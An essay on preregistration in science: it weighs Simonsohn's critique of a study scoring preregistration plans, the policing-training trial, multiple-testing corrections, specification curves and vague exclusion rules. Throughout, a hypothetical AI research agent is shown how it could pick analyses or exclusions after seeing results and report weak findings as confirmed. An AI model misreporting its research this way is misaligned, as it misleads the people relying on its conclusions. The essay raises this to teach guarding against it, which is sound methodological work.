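Uri Simonsohn, who co-wrote *False-Positive Psychology* and helped design AsPredicted, objects to how the 300-study project judged plans in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre‑registrations Critique* (2024). Simonsohn argues that the only purpose of a plan is to help readers tell confirmatory from exploratory analysis, and so spot p-hacking and HARKing, and that anything else in it is clutter. AsPredicted's short form reflects that view, so Simonsohn has a stake in the argument, but the objections should still be judged on their merits.

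Van den Akker and colleagues reported that more comprehensive templates typically yielded more producible plans, and that AsPredicted did worse than the longer OSF form. Simonsohn found that 85% of the OSF plans came from the Prereg Challenge, whose organisers checked that each plan contained enough information and let researchers revise plans that fell short. The AsPredicted plans came from regularly published papers and had not been checked this way. The Prereg Challenge had therefore already screened most of the OSF plans for the quality the study was measuring, and readers of the paper could not have known this.

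In a published reply on behalf of the co-authors, van den Akker conceded that the data cannot support strong causal claims about templates and said that the paper does not make any. Van den Akker also listed four contributions that do not depend on comparing templates: the largest sample of preregistered publications so far, trends over time, common types of deviation, and how often researchers disclose them.

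Simonsohn is right about the comparison, and the reply more or less accepts his point. The paper's abstract still recommends more comprehensive templates, which makes little sense unless templates affect quality. In the gambling study, whose plans came from outside the competition's sample, the five AsPredicted plans had a median score of 0.83, and the plans on the longer OSF form had a median of 0.82. Five plans are too few to settle the question, but they don't support the idea that the short form does worse.

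Even with this confound, the plans themselves scored poorly. If organisers screened most of the OSF plans before the researchers scored them, ordinary OSF plans are probably no better than the ones scored. The structured plans in Bakker's study had been through the same competition's check, and their median score was still only 0.81 out of 3.

Simonsohn also objects that the coders read each plan in isolation. They gave no credit when a plan referred to another paper for details, even if the study replicated that paper. They also marked plans down for not stating whether the researchers would use p-values or Bayes factors (an alternative measure of evidence), one-sided or two-sided tests, or what threshold they would apply. Yet almost every published test in behavioural science is two-sided with a 5% threshold, so a reader who knows the field will fill in those details.

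This is a good objection where a convention exists. A fair reader would take silence about the threshold to mean 5%, and a one-sided test would stand out in the finished paper. In Bakker's sample, 85% of the unstructured plans score 0 on this item, so that figure exaggerates how much choice the researchers had. The scoring of blinding (keeping participants or experimenters from knowing who is in which group) had a related problem. Bakker and colleagues usually coded a plan that never mentioned blinding as "not applicable", but researchers who wrote on the structured form that there would be no blinding, or that it did not apply, often got a 0. The structured plans therefore scored worse on this item even though they gave readers more information, and Bakker and colleagues consider those scores unrepresentative.

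But readers cannot fill every gap by assuming the usual convention. Psychologists have no standard rule for outliers, and they often have several reasonable ways to handle missing answers or choose control variables. When a plan omits these choices, even an expert cannot tell what the researchers intended.

Simonsohn notes that even the lowest-scoring AsPredicted plan in the sample, equivalent to 8 out of 100, gave enough detail to rule out all four kinds of p-hacking simulated in *False-Positive Psychology*, which together produced a false-positive rate of 60.7%. The plan described an experiment in which participants would circle either "we" or "I" in a text, and predicted that circling "we" would improve spatial memory, especially among white participants. It specified two conditions, about 130 participants, the outcome (the number of items whose location participants identified correctly),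 and a two-by-two analysis followed by tests within the separate groups. The average AsPredicted plan scored about five times as high.

The plan that scored 8 out of 100 is more useful than its score suggests, but it is not binding. Simonsohn acknowledges that it has no rule for exclusions, allows some flexibility in the sample size and does not describe the analysis clearly enough. The hypothesis is also ambiguous. The researchers could claim support if "we" improved memory overall, or if it helped white participants more than others. Accepting either result would raise their chance of a false positive from 5% to nearly 10%, even before any exclusions. That is far lower than 60.7%, but still about twice the rate readers would assume.

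Van den Akker and colleagues scored whether somebody could carry out the study from the plan, whereas Simonsohn wants to know how much p-hacking the plan would expose. An average score does not measure either very well, because it gives major and minor choices equal weight. In Bakker's study, at least 90% of plans on either form scored 0 for the estimation method and software package, and those zeros lowered the average as much as zeros for outliers did. A score of 0.81 out of 3 therefore does not mean a plan blocked 27% of the possible p-hacking. The scores for particular choices are more informative, and the results for outliers and missing data are credible because Ofosu and Posner found the same weakness in different plans, using a different method.

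Simonsohn's last point is that a preregistration can be too long to be useful. A plan only helps if somebody reads it alongside the paper, and people seldom read long documents they can avoid, such as terms of service. The preregistration for the 300-study project ran to 6,247 words, about 1,000 more than *False-Positive Psychology*. By his argument, background and justifications make a plan less useful even when they are accurate.

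More detailed plans do take longer to read and write. When Ofosu and Posner surveyed 155 researchers in 2018, only 34% said they had ever consulted the plan of a paper they were reviewing. The survey does not show that length put the others off, but few reviewers would welcome another 6,000 words. Asked how long a plan takes to prepare, researchers most often said two to four weeks, and more than a quarter said over a month. Still, many of the missing rules would be short. "We will exclude anyone who answers fewer than eight of the ten questions, and nobody else" takes one line, and it does more to prevent p-hacking than a page on why the study is interesting. Simonsohn would presumably agree, since one fault he finds in the low-scoring plan is that it has no rule for exclusions.

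The reply did not take up the points about convention, the low-scoring plan or length.

### Whether loose plans lead to worse results

A plan can leave choices open without anyone abusing them. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues) examined whether preregistration changes results by matching each of 193 of the preregistered studies with a similar study that was not preregistered. If preregistration prevents p-hacking, the preregistered studies should have fewer significant results and smaller effects.

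About 69% of the results in the preregistered studies were positive, compared with 68% in studies that were not preregistered. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference was not statistically significant. The preregistered studies also had larger samples, averaging about 960 participants against 537. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could have hidden a drop in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not change the result.

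Van den Akker and colleagues conclude that preregistration did not appear to prevent p-hacking. Their comparison did not separate tight plans from loose ones, so it cannot show that looseness was the reason. Looseness would explain the result, since a researcher whose plan permits a dozen analyses can search for significance almost as freely as one without a plan. The comparison was also imprecise. Its 99% confidence interval is compatible with a share of positive results between roughly 55% and 79% in the preregistered studies, and a fall from 68% to 55% would be worthwhile. Researchers who preregister may also differ from those who do not, and the share of positive results is a crude sign of p-hacking because it also depends on how many of the hypotheses are true.

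Earlier evidence was more encouraging. Heirene and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Schäfer and Schwarz in which preregistered psychology studies had considerably smaller effects than other studies. However, that sample included Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. This makes small and null effects more likely to be published, whether or not the plan constrains the researchers.

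*Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing whether detail matters. It examines 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Researchers calculate p-values from test statistics, and p-hacking tends to leave too many of these statistics just past the threshold for significance. Preregistered studies as a whole showed about as much p-hacking as the others, but those with a complete pre-analysis plan showed significantly less.

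This fits the idea that detailed plans reduce p-hacking and that registration alone does little. But the researchers chose whether to write a full plan, and people willing to spend weeks on one may already have been less inclined to p-hack.

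## Hypotheses worded so that most results fit

A researcher can register a hypothesis, test it as planned and report support for it even though few possible results would have contradicted it. The agent's plan for the honesty study begins with such a hypothesis: "We expect the method to change honesty, and the effect may depend on task difficulty." Suppose the agent compares models trained with and without the new method, first on easy tasks and then on hard ones. On each set, the honesty score can rise significantly, fall significantly or show no significant change. Eight of the nine possible combinations fit the hypothesis, and only a study with no significant change on either set would contradict it.

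Wording a hypothesis so that most results fit it can raise the false-positive rate. Even when the error rate is what the researcher promised, the resulting claim can be less informative than it seems.

### No stated direction

The hypothesis "The method will change honesty" does not predict whether honesty will go up or down. If the agent runs a single two-sided test at the 5% threshold, leaving out the direction does not affect the false-positive rate. When the method does nothing, chance produces a significant rise 2.5% of the time and a significant fall 2.5% of the time, so an agent that counts either as a success still has a 5% false-positive rate.

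If a plan leaves open both the direction of the effect and the type of test, and the agent picks a one-sided test to match the sign it sees, the false-positive rate doubles from 5% to 10%. Bakan described this practice in 1966. Wicherts and colleagues conclude that a preregistered hypothesis needs to specify a direction.

Many hypotheses do not specify the direction or size of the effect they predict. In one sample of studies examined in *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology*, 28% predicted only that two things would be associated, and none specified how large an effect it was looking for. The same article points out that when a study has enough statistical power to detect even small effects, a directional hypothesis has about a 50% chance of success, and one without a direction is almost certain to succeed. Few training methods would leave a model's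 scores exactly unchanged, so an agent that can easily ask a model another hundred thousand questions will nearly always find that the method "changed honesty". The difference would be real, but it might be far too small to matter.

Stating a direction does not help much if the rest of the hypothesis is vague. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* gives the example "stress impairs memory performance", which does not specify the kind of stress or how to measure memory. A researcher could attribute worse memory to cognitive overload, or better memory to stress sharpening focus.

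### A moderator named as a possibility

The honesty plan lists task difficulty as a possible moderator, a variable that changes the size or direction of an effect. This gives the agent a reason to test easy and hard tasks separately. If the method does nothing and the two results are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If the two sets are equally informative, adding a test of all tasks together raises the chance to about 11.5%, and also testing the difference between easy and hard tasks raises it to about 13%. When the same models answer both sets, the results will probably be correlated, and the chance for the two separate tests will be somewhat below 9.75%.

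These figures apply only if everyone agrees which tasks are hard. The agent could define difficulty by how often people get a task wrong, by the task's length or by the untrained model's score, and could choose from many cut-offs between easy and hard. Each new definition is another chance of a false positive. Wicherts and colleagues describe the same flexibility with age, which researchers can split into two or three groups at various cut-offs or treat as a continuous number.

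The phrase "may depend" also cannot turn out to be wrong, because if difficulty makes no difference, it is still true that it might have. A researcher who wants to test a moderator has to predict something like "the improvement will be larger on hard tasks" and then test that difference directly. Suppose honesty rises by 3 points on hard tasks and 2 points on easy ones, each with a standard error of 1.4. The p-values are about 0.03 and 0.15, so only the result for hard tasks is significant. But if the two estimates are independent, the p-value for the one-point difference between them is about 0.6, so the results don't show that the method works on hard tasks but not on easy ones. *Evaluate What Is Claimed to Be Confirmed* (Höfler, Kräplin and colleagues, 2025) offers a form for checking whether a claim could have failed, which includes a question about this kind of crude comparison of p-values.

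### Predictions joined by "or"

Suppose the agent predicts that the method will make the model admit ignorance more often or flatter users less. Thompson and Skau (2023), in *On the scope of scientific hypotheses*, explain why this is a weaker claim than either prediction alone. They call one hypothesis narrower than another if its truth guarantees the truth of the other. "A and B" is narrower than "A", which is narrower than "A or B". If neither effect exists and the tests are independent, the false positive rate rises in the same order, from 0.25% for "A and B" to 5% for "A" and 9.75% for "A or B".

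A stricter threshold of 2.5% for each test brings the false-positive rate for "A or B" down to just under 5%. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that researchers need this adjustment when they make a joint claim, such as "at least one of these effects exists", but not when they make a separate claim about each effect. The distinction is reasonable, but it works only if the claim stays the same after the results are in. An agent could register two separate predictions, each at the 5% threshold, find support for one and conclude that "the method makes models more honest". That is a joint claim, made without the stricter threshold that such a claim needs. Readers often cannot tell from the plan which kind of claim the researchers intended, which may be one reason Bakker's two coders so rarely agreed on the number of hypotheses.

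### No rule for what counts as support

A plan can contain a single prediction, with a direction and no moderators, and still leave open which results would count as support. If honesty rose by 0.4 points out of 100 with a p-value of 0.03, the agent could report support because the result is significant. If it instead rose by 3 points with a p-value of 0.08, the agent could still report support because the effect is large and in the expected direction. Without a rule in the plan for what counts as support, a fair reader might have to accept either conclusion.

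Lakens (2019) argues in *The value of preregistration for psychological science* that researchers should specify both the test they will run and the results that would lead them to conclude that their prediction was wrong. This usually means choosing the smallest effect that would count as support, because no study can distinguish an effect of zero from a sufficiently tiny one. For the honesty study, the agent might choose 2 points and base the verdict on the 95% confidence interval, a range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. The data would support the prediction if the whole interval is above 2, contradict it if the whole interval is below 2, and be inconclusive if the interval includes 2.

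When a study has several analyses, the plan also needs a rule for combining them. Höfler and colleagues' form includes questions on how a paper did this and which results would have led to the opposite conclusion. This is especially relevant to agents. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt could reverse most of one agent's verdicts while barely changing its estimates.

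### Severe tests

These hypotheses don't undergo what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and would probably have agreed less had it been false. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, argues that severity is the reason to fix hypotheses in advance. Searching through many analyses makes a test less severe because it increases the probability that the procedure will pass a false hypothesis (Rubin, 2025).

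The same data can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, recount Mayo's example of a water plant whose faulty cooling system may be discharging water that is too hot. The water should be about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an emergency for the ecosystem. A hundred measurements average 152 degrees, with a standard error of 1. If the true temperature were 150, the average would be below 152 more than 97% of the time, so the claim "above 150" has passed a severe test. If the true temperature were 153, the average would be 152 or less only about 16% of the time, so the claim "above 153" has not passed. Readers who saw only the headline "water significantly too hot" could not tell which claim the data supported.

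"The method will change honesty" is a poor hypothesis because it is too vague, a fault that severity in this sense does not fully explain. With one two-sided test, a method that did nothing would fail 95% of the time, so the claim can pass a fairly severe test. Van Dongen and colleagues object that Mayo's definition ignores how specific a prediction is, and they borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One theory predicts that it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts which three days. In a 30-day month, the first theory can come true in 4,060 ways and the second in only one. Lakens follows Mayo but still takes specificity into account, noting that a darts player who predicts and hits a bullseye is more impressive than one who predicts hitting the board.

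Suppose the agent in the honesty study believes that the method works by rewarding the model for admitting doubt, and honesty then rises significantly. The finding that honesty rose is well supported, because a method that had no effect or reduced honesty would produce a significant rise at most 2.5% of the time. The agent's explanation has gained much less support. The agent registered only a "change", so it could have presented a fall as a success too, perhaps by arguing that the rewards taught the model to feign doubt. A paper that reports "as predicted, the method changed honesty" therefore overstates the support for the explanation.

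Preregistration alone does not remove this problem. Lakens argues that a plan lets readers judge how severe a test was, and may show that the test was weak. A hedged hypothesis is therefore less harmful if readers see its original wording. A paper that reports only that its preregistered hypothesis was supported is more likely to mislead them.

### Honest and protective hedging

Researchers often hedge because they don't know what will happen. If nobody has tried the training method before, the agent may have no good reason to predict a rise rather than a fall, and forcing it to choose would produce a guess presented as a theory. Thompson and Skau defend broad hypotheses for this reason. They imagine a researcher who suspects that virtual reality makes people misjudge how much exercise they have done. The researcher could predict that accuracy falls by 0.5% for each hour of use, but if that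 failed, they could keep trying other equally precise numbers indefinitely. Thompson and Skau think it is better to establish first whether there is any relationship.

This is a good argument for broad hypotheses, but it doesn't justify vague ones, and Thompson and Skau make the same distinction. "We will quantify depression in patients after treatment" is vague because it doesn't say how the researchers will measure depression. A plan to use two named mood scales and test whether either or both change is broad, but readers know what the researchers will do. Wicherts and colleagues require hypotheses to predict a direction, which is too strict here. If researchers commit to a single two-sided test in advance, they can't choose the test after seeing the data. They only give up the claim that the result confirmed a directional theory.

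The agent could therefore admit its uncertainty in a plan like this:

> We do not know whether the method raises or lowers honesty. We will run one two-sided test, at the 5% threshold, on the average score across all tasks. We will count a significant rise as evidence for the method, a significant fall as evidence against it, and any other result as inconclusive. We will report differences between easy and hard tasks as exploratory.

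| Result | What the original sentence lets the agent report | What the new plan requires |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty rises overall | The method changed honesty, as expected | Evidence in favour of the method |
| Honesty falls overall | The method changed honesty, as expected | Evidence against the method |
| No significant change overall, but a rise on hard tasks | The effect depends on difficulty, as expected | No verdict, and an idea to test on new data |
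| No significant change anywhere | No support, or a need for more runs | No verdict |

The new plan is more explicit than the original about what the agent does not know, and it gives the agent less freedom. Its hedge shows readers how little the agent knew and what each result will mean, while the original hedge only protects the agent, whatever the agent's motive for writing it. The new plan is not yet binding because it does not name the benchmarks or define an anomalous run.

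Some journals already ask for this kind of commitment. PCI Registered Reports, a platform that reviews research plans before the results are known, lets researchers propose to estimate something without stating a hypothesis. But if a quantitative study does test hypotheses, its full plan must include a table giving the interpretation of each possible outcome and any theory that the results could show to be wrong. The *Journal of Consumer Research* also asks authors, in its Registered Report guidelines (JCR 2026), to commit to a specific interpretation in advance, and suggests a flow chart of the possible conclusions.

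A researcher can fill in a table of what each result would mean and write "consistent with our theory" in every row, so a reviewer still has to check that some plausible result would count against the hypothesis. People may disagree about that. When five of the researchers behind Höfler's form applied it to the same claim about school bullying, they differed on whether the hypothesis made a clear prediction. A planner also can't foresee every pattern worth explaining, but a researcher can report a surprising pattern as exploratory without having interpreted it in advance.

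## Long lists of outcomes

Even if the honesty plan named all ten benchmarks and defined every score, the agent could still choose its conclusion after seeing the results unless the plan included a rule for combining them. If honesty rose significantly on two benchmarks and didn't change on the other eight, the agent could report that the method works, that it works for certain kinds of honesty, or that it mostly fails.

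### The chance of at least one false positive

If the method has no effect, the chance of at least one false positive among *m* independent tests at the 5% threshold is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^*m*.

For ten benchmarks this is 40%. For 43 outcomes, the number in a real plan discussed below, it is 89%.

Benchmarks that measure the same trait are rarely independent, because a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. If the ten results were perfectly correlated, they would amount to a single test, and the chance of at least one false positive would be 5%. If every pair of test statistics had a correlation of 0.5, that chance would be about 29% for ten outcomes and 59% for 43. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false positives, which is 0.5 for ten tests and just over two for 43, but it makes them cluster. The agent is then less likely to get any false positives than if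 the tests were independent, but more likely to get several at once, and these will seem to confirm each other.

The formula applies when one success is enough. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, makes this point about endpoints, the outcomes regulators use to judge a drug. Several endpoints are normal in drug development, according to the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), so how a trial combines them matters a great deal, as it does for the ten benchmarks. The table assumes that the method has no effect and, except in the last row, that the benchmarks are independent.

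| The agent will report an effect if | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| At least one benchmark has p < 0.05 | 40% |
| At least two benchmarks have p < 0.05 | 8.6% |
| At least three benchmarks have p < 0.05 | 1.2% |
| At least one benchmark has p < 0.005 | 4.9% |
| The average of the ten scores has p < 0.05 | 5% |

Any of these rules would determine how the agent reaches its verdict, though the first is a poor one. If the agent doesn't choose a rule in advance, it can wait for the results and then pick whichever rule they satisfy.

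### A police-training experiment

*Arresting Flexibility* (Simonsohn, 2025) examines a plan of this kind for a large field experiment. The experiment, reported in *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023), tested a course that teaches police officers to consider more than one explanation for what they see. The researchers randomly assigned 1,059 of 2,070 Chicago officers to the course, which had four four-hour sessions, and then compared the two groups' records. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading journal in its field, published the study in 2025. Simonsohn admires the question and the design but thinks the main results are not really statistically significant.

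The plan lists 10 primary outcomes and at least 33 secondary ones. Simonsohn can't give an exact total because it is sometimes unclear whether the researchers would only combine a group of measures into one index or also test each measure separately. Three of the primary outcomes are overlapping counts of the use of force. Chicago's police grade force as Level 1 (including wristlocks), Level 2 (including Tasers) or Level 3 (including shootings). The three outcomes are the numbers of incidents at any level, at Level 1 or 2, and at Level 2 or 3.

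The plan also leaves the time period open. It commits the researchers to analysing outcomes for up to 12 months after the training, along with "relevant sub-periods". Even if every period must start when the training ends and last a whole number of months, the plan permits 36 analyses of force alone, because each of the three measures can be analysed over twelve periods.

The study's headline result on force is a 23% fall in incidents at Levels 1 and 2 during the first four months (p = 0.051). The table compares it with some of the alternatives. The 12-month figure comes from the published version, as cited by Simonsohn, and the other p-values come from the 2023 working paper.

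| Force counted | Months after training | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 (headline result) | 1–4 | 0.051 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 1–3 | 0.056 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 1–12 | 0.152 |
| All levels | 1–4 | 0.108 |
| Levels 2 and 3 | 1–4 | 0.239 |
| All levels | 1–6 | Not reported |

Simonsohn shows how easy it is to justify any of these by first pretending that the headline result came from the third row. He argues that twelve months provide the most data and that a course on interpreting situations may not affect the most extreme incidents. He then pretends that the result came from the last row, and argues that a course's effect is probably strongest early on and that, with only six months of data, it makes sense to include every kind of force. Both arguments are sensible, and a reader would probably have accepted either one in the paper.

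The second headline result is a 23% fall in discretionary arrests (for charges such as disorderly conduct or disobeying an officer), with a p-value of 0.048. Simonsohn concludes that the researchers p-hacked, but he describes this as an ordinary human failing and says he is not accusing them of cheating.

### What the researchers' reply answers

According to Simonsohn's summary of their reply, the researchers say they chose four months because that was when they assessed the officers in person, and left out Level 3 because such incidents are very rare. The working paper gives the same reasons and reports only 20 Level 3 incidents in the year after the training.

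The first reason explains why four months is a sensible period, but the researchers could have made it the main period in the plan with a single sentence. The assessments ran from March to July 2021 and the plan is dated 10 August 2021, so they already knew about the four-month assessment when they wrote it. They told Simonsohn that they ran all of their analyses after writing the plan. If so, the plan came before the results, but it still let them choose the period afterwards.

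The second reason is also sound, since 20 incidents are too few to reveal an effect on lethal force, but leaving them out made the training look more effective. When Dube and colleagues included Level 3, the estimated reduction in force shrank from 8.9 to 7.4 incidents per 1,000 officers a month, and the p-value doubled. This implies that trained officers had about 1.5 more Level 3 incidents per 1,000 a month than the control group. The difference may well be due to chance, especially as the records count an incident once for every officer involved. Shootings were presumably rare before the study too, so the researchers could have named Levels 1 and 2 as the main measure in advance.

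The result for arrests holds up better than Simonsohn's account suggests. In the working paper, its p-value is 0.029 over three months, 0.048 over four, and 0.038 over twelve. Researchers looking for the smallest p-value would not have chosen four months.

Simonsohn also argues that the arrests result cannot make the force result more credible. If the two outcomes are closely related, the second adds little, and if they are unrelated, two real effects should rarely both have p-values so close to 0.05, which suggests p-hacking. This argument is too strong, because the correlation between the two outcomes was only 0.16 in the control group. If the researchers had fixed both tests in advance, the results together would have a p-value of roughly 0.01. Two modest effects in a slightly underpowered study could easily produce two p-values near 0.05, but so could a search through dozens of analyses,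 which the plan doesn't allow readers to rule out.

The reply does not include the missing analyses. Other researchers cannot run them because the police data are proprietary, and repeating the experiment would require another police department. Meanwhile, J-PAL (2025), a research centre that promotes randomised evaluations of social policy, has summarised the study in a policy brief.

### Marking some outcomes as primary

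A common safeguard is to separate primary outcomes, which decide whether the study succeeded, from secondary ones. This works if there are very few primary outcomes and the researchers don't change them later. The policing plan had ten primary outcomes, so if the training did nothing and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive among those ten alone would be 40%.

The paper also did not keep to the plan's division between primary and secondary outcomes. Of the four outcomes in its main table of field results, force and discretionary arrests were primary, an index of officers' general activity was secondary, and days off because of injury were not in the plan. Dube and colleagues moved another primary outcome, complaints against officers, to an appendix, where it shows no significant effect. They explain that the data were incomplete because a complaint takes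 five months on average to enter the records. The abstract of the published version, *A Cognitive View of Policing* (2025), also reports fewer arrests of Black civilians. The plan included the civilian's race only to divide up the results, and the researchers looked at it more closely after a referee suggested it.

The researchers gave a reason for each change and disclosed that injuries were not in the plan. But injuries are the most striking result in the table. Trained officers took about half as many days off for injuries as the control group (p = 0.001), and the researchers use the savings to argue that the course pays for itself. The effect appeared only in the first four months. It was close to zero in months 5 to 8, and in months 9 to 12 trained officers took more days off than the control group, though the difference was not significant.

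David McKenzie, an economist who reviewed such plans in the World Bank's *How good are pre-analysis plans in practice*, suggests an exercise for researchers who find it hard to cut down a list. They imagine having room for only one table or figure and decide, before seeing the data, what it would report. For the honesty study, this might be the average score across all ten benchmarks. The paper could still include the individual scores, but they would not affect the verdict.

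### Correcting for multiple tests

Researchers who want several outcomes to count can require stronger evidence for each one. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. A threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.005 for ten tests and about 0.0012 for 43. The chance of at least one false positive can't be greater than the sum of the chances for the separate tests, so it stays at or below 5% no matter how the outcomes are correlated.

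The correction makes real effects harder to detect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect with one test at the 5% threshold has about a 50% chance of detecting it at the threshold for ten tests, and about a 33% chance at the threshold for 43. To get back to 80% with 43 tests, the study would need slightly more than twice as many participants. Researchers who correct honestly for a long list therefore have a good reason to shorten it.

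Neither headline result in the policing study would pass a Bonferroni correction, even for those two tests alone, which would set the threshold at 0.025. The researchers used a less strict method that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This method turns each p-value into a q-value, the lowest false discovery rate at which the result would still count as significant. Both results had a q-value of 0.054.

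The researchers calculated these q-values within "families" of related outcomes. The family they called adverse policing outcomes contained only two, discretionary arrests and the headline measure of force, both over four months. Simonsohn objects that they defined the families after the fact and made them far too small, leaving out other measures and periods they could have used. A correction accounts only for the tests in the family, so it can't make up for a search done before anyone defined the family.

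Suppose the agent in the honesty study tests ten independent benchmarks, picks the one with the smallest p-value, and groups it with one other benchmark as a family called "core honesty". The Bonferroni threshold for two tests is 0.025. If the method does nothing, the chance that at least one of the ten benchmarks passes this threshold is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. But the agent would report a corrected result, so readers would take the false-positive rate to be 5%. With 43 outcomes instead of ten, the actual rate would be about 66%.

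There may be no right number of tests to correct for when an outcome was never on the list. The p-value for officers' injuries is close to the threshold for 43 tests, but injuries would be a 44th outcome, and readers don't know how many other unlisted measures the researchers could have reported instead. Simonsohn suggests that the researchers publish the codebook for their data, so that readers can at least see which measures were available.

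A plan that relies on a correction therefore has to name the method and list every test in the family, with the time period for each. The statement "We will correct for multiple comparisons" omits these essential details.

### Reporting every outcome

Researchers can also promise to report every outcome on the list, whatever the result. Readers can then see that two significant results came from 43 tests, and can apply a correction themselves. Researchers often fail to report every outcome, as Ofosu and Posner found, but they may not be hiding anything. McKenzie describes how null results on intermediate steps move to a paper's appendix, and then disappear as referees ask for more and more checks. To prevent this, Simonsohn wants economics journals to require a readable document that reports every preregistered analysis and refers back to the plan.

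Such a document would be much harder to produce for a plan like the policing one. The researchers could report all ten primary outcomes over four months and still leave out the other eleven periods the plan allows. A full account would need at least 120 results, one for each outcome in each period.

Full reporting also doesn't settle what the results mean. In *Transparency Makes Research Evaluable*, an earlier critique of a different field experiment on crime, Simmons and Simonsohn (2022) praised the researchers for posting their data and code and showing many analyses, including some that were not significant, but objected that the analyses had departed from the plan. Readers of a complete report on the ten benchmarks could likewise disagree about the verdict, unless the plan had a rule for reaching one.

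### Specification curve analysis

Researchers who have already collected their data under a loose plan can run all the analyses it permits and judge them together. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a method for doing this in *Specification Curve* (2015), where a specification is one complete way of analysing the data. *Nature Human Behaviour* published a later version as *Specification curve analysis* (2020).

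The method has three steps. First, researchers list every decision the analysis requires and the reasonable options for each, then keep the combinations that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't repeat another combination. Second, they run them all and plot the estimates from smallest to largest to produce the curve. Under each estimate, the chart marks the choices behind it, so readers can see which decisions matter. Third, they run a single statistical test on the whole set.

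Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to a disputed finding that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. They identified five main decisions, such as which storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name. The options combined into 1,728 reasonable specifications, with estimates ranging from one fewer death to twelve more. Most estimates were in the predicted direction, but only 37 of them, or 2.1% of all specifications, were significant. If names made no difference, an average of 2.5% of valid tests would still be significant in that direction.

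Critics had already published four letters proposing analyses in which the effect disappeared, and the original researchers disputed whether those analyses were valid. The curve made it unnecessary to settle that argument, because changing almost any other arbitrary decision made the effect non-significant, even with the original choice of storms and the original treatment of property damage.

The 1,728 results all come from the same storms, so a correction that assumes independent tests would not suit them. The third step therefore uses a permutation test. Researchers shuffle the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves the rest of the data intact, and run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data. They repeat this many times. If the real data yield more significant results than all but 5% of the shuffled datasets, the 1,728 results as a whole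 are significant at the 5% level. They can test hundreds of specifications without raising the false-positive rate, because the shuffled data go through the same search as the real data.

Simonsohn recommends this for the policing study. The researchers would repeatedly shuffle which officers had taken the course, within the units and shifts used in the original randomisation, and analyse every measure and period the plan allows. Readers would then know how often a course with no effect would produce results as strong as the real ones. The researchers do not take up the suggestion in their reply.

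Researchers can also register a specification curve before they have results. Simonsohn and colleagues see an advantage over an ordinary plan, in which researchers may commit to one of several valid analyses without knowing that another would have led to the opposite conclusion. An agent can run 1,728 analyses with little more effort than one. The plan can include all of them and still permit only one verdict, provided it lists the specifications and names the joint test.

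An agent that chooses the specifications after seeing the results can drop the unfavourable ones as "invalid", just as it could choose a convenient family of tests for a multiple-comparisons correction. Competent researchers also disagree about which specifications are reasonable, and a long list of weak ones can hide a real effect. If the police course reduced arrests but not force, a joint test of both could detect a change without showing which outcome had changed. A specification curve is easiest to interpret when its specifications measure the same thing in different ways, such as force over four, six or twelve months. For outcomes that measure different things, the plan still needs a rule for combining them.

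## Exclusion rules and other choices left to judgment

The honesty plan ends with a promise to "exclude anomalous runs", and the study's result can depend on what counts as "anomalous". Suppose the agent trains five models with the new method and five without it, then tests all ten on the same benchmark. The models trained without the method score 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64 out of 100. Those trained with it score 54, 63, 64, 65 and 66. All ten runs finish, but the training error jumps partway through the best run without the method. In that run and in the worst run with the method, more than 5% of the answers are unreadable to the scoring program.

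The table gives four reasonable readings of "anomalous" and the result of an ordinary t-test (the standard test for a difference between two averages) under each.

| A run is anomalous if | Runs excluded | Estimated gain in honesty | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It crashed before the end of training | None | 0.4 points | 0.86 |
| Its training error jumped | The best run without the method | 0.9 points | 0.73 |
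| Its score is more than two standard deviations from the average of all ten | The worst run with the method | 2.5 points | 0.04 |
| More than 5% of its answers were unreadable | The best run without the method and the worst run with it | 3.0 points | 0.02 |

An agent that has seen the scores can pick either of the significant results and truthfully report that it excluded anomalous runs. It can apply even the standard deviation rule in two ways, comparing each score with all ten scores or only with its own group of five. The second way excludes nothing, because no score in a group of five can be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the group's average.

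### Vague rules and exact ones

Plans leave many other choices to judgment in the same way. The table pairs some typical wording with a rule that makes the choice in advance. All the examples are invented.

| Choice | Reserves judgment | Settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers | "We will remove extreme scores where appropriate." | "We will keep every score, however extreme." |
| Failed attention checks | "We will exclude participants who do not seem to be paying attention." | "We will exclude anyone who gets either attention question wrong, and nobody else for inattention." |
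| Incomplete records | "We will use multiple imputation if necessary." | "We will count every unanswered question as wrong." |
| Crashed or malformed runs | "We will discard failed runs." | "We will restart a crashed run once from its last saved copy. If it crashes again, we will give it the untrained model's score. We will count unreadable answers as dishonest and keep every other run." |
| Covariates | "We will adjust for relevant characteristics." | "We will adjust for age and for the score before the study, and for nothing else." |
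| Sample size | "We will recruit at least 100 people." | "We will recruit until 30 June, however many people sign up, and will not look at any results before then." |

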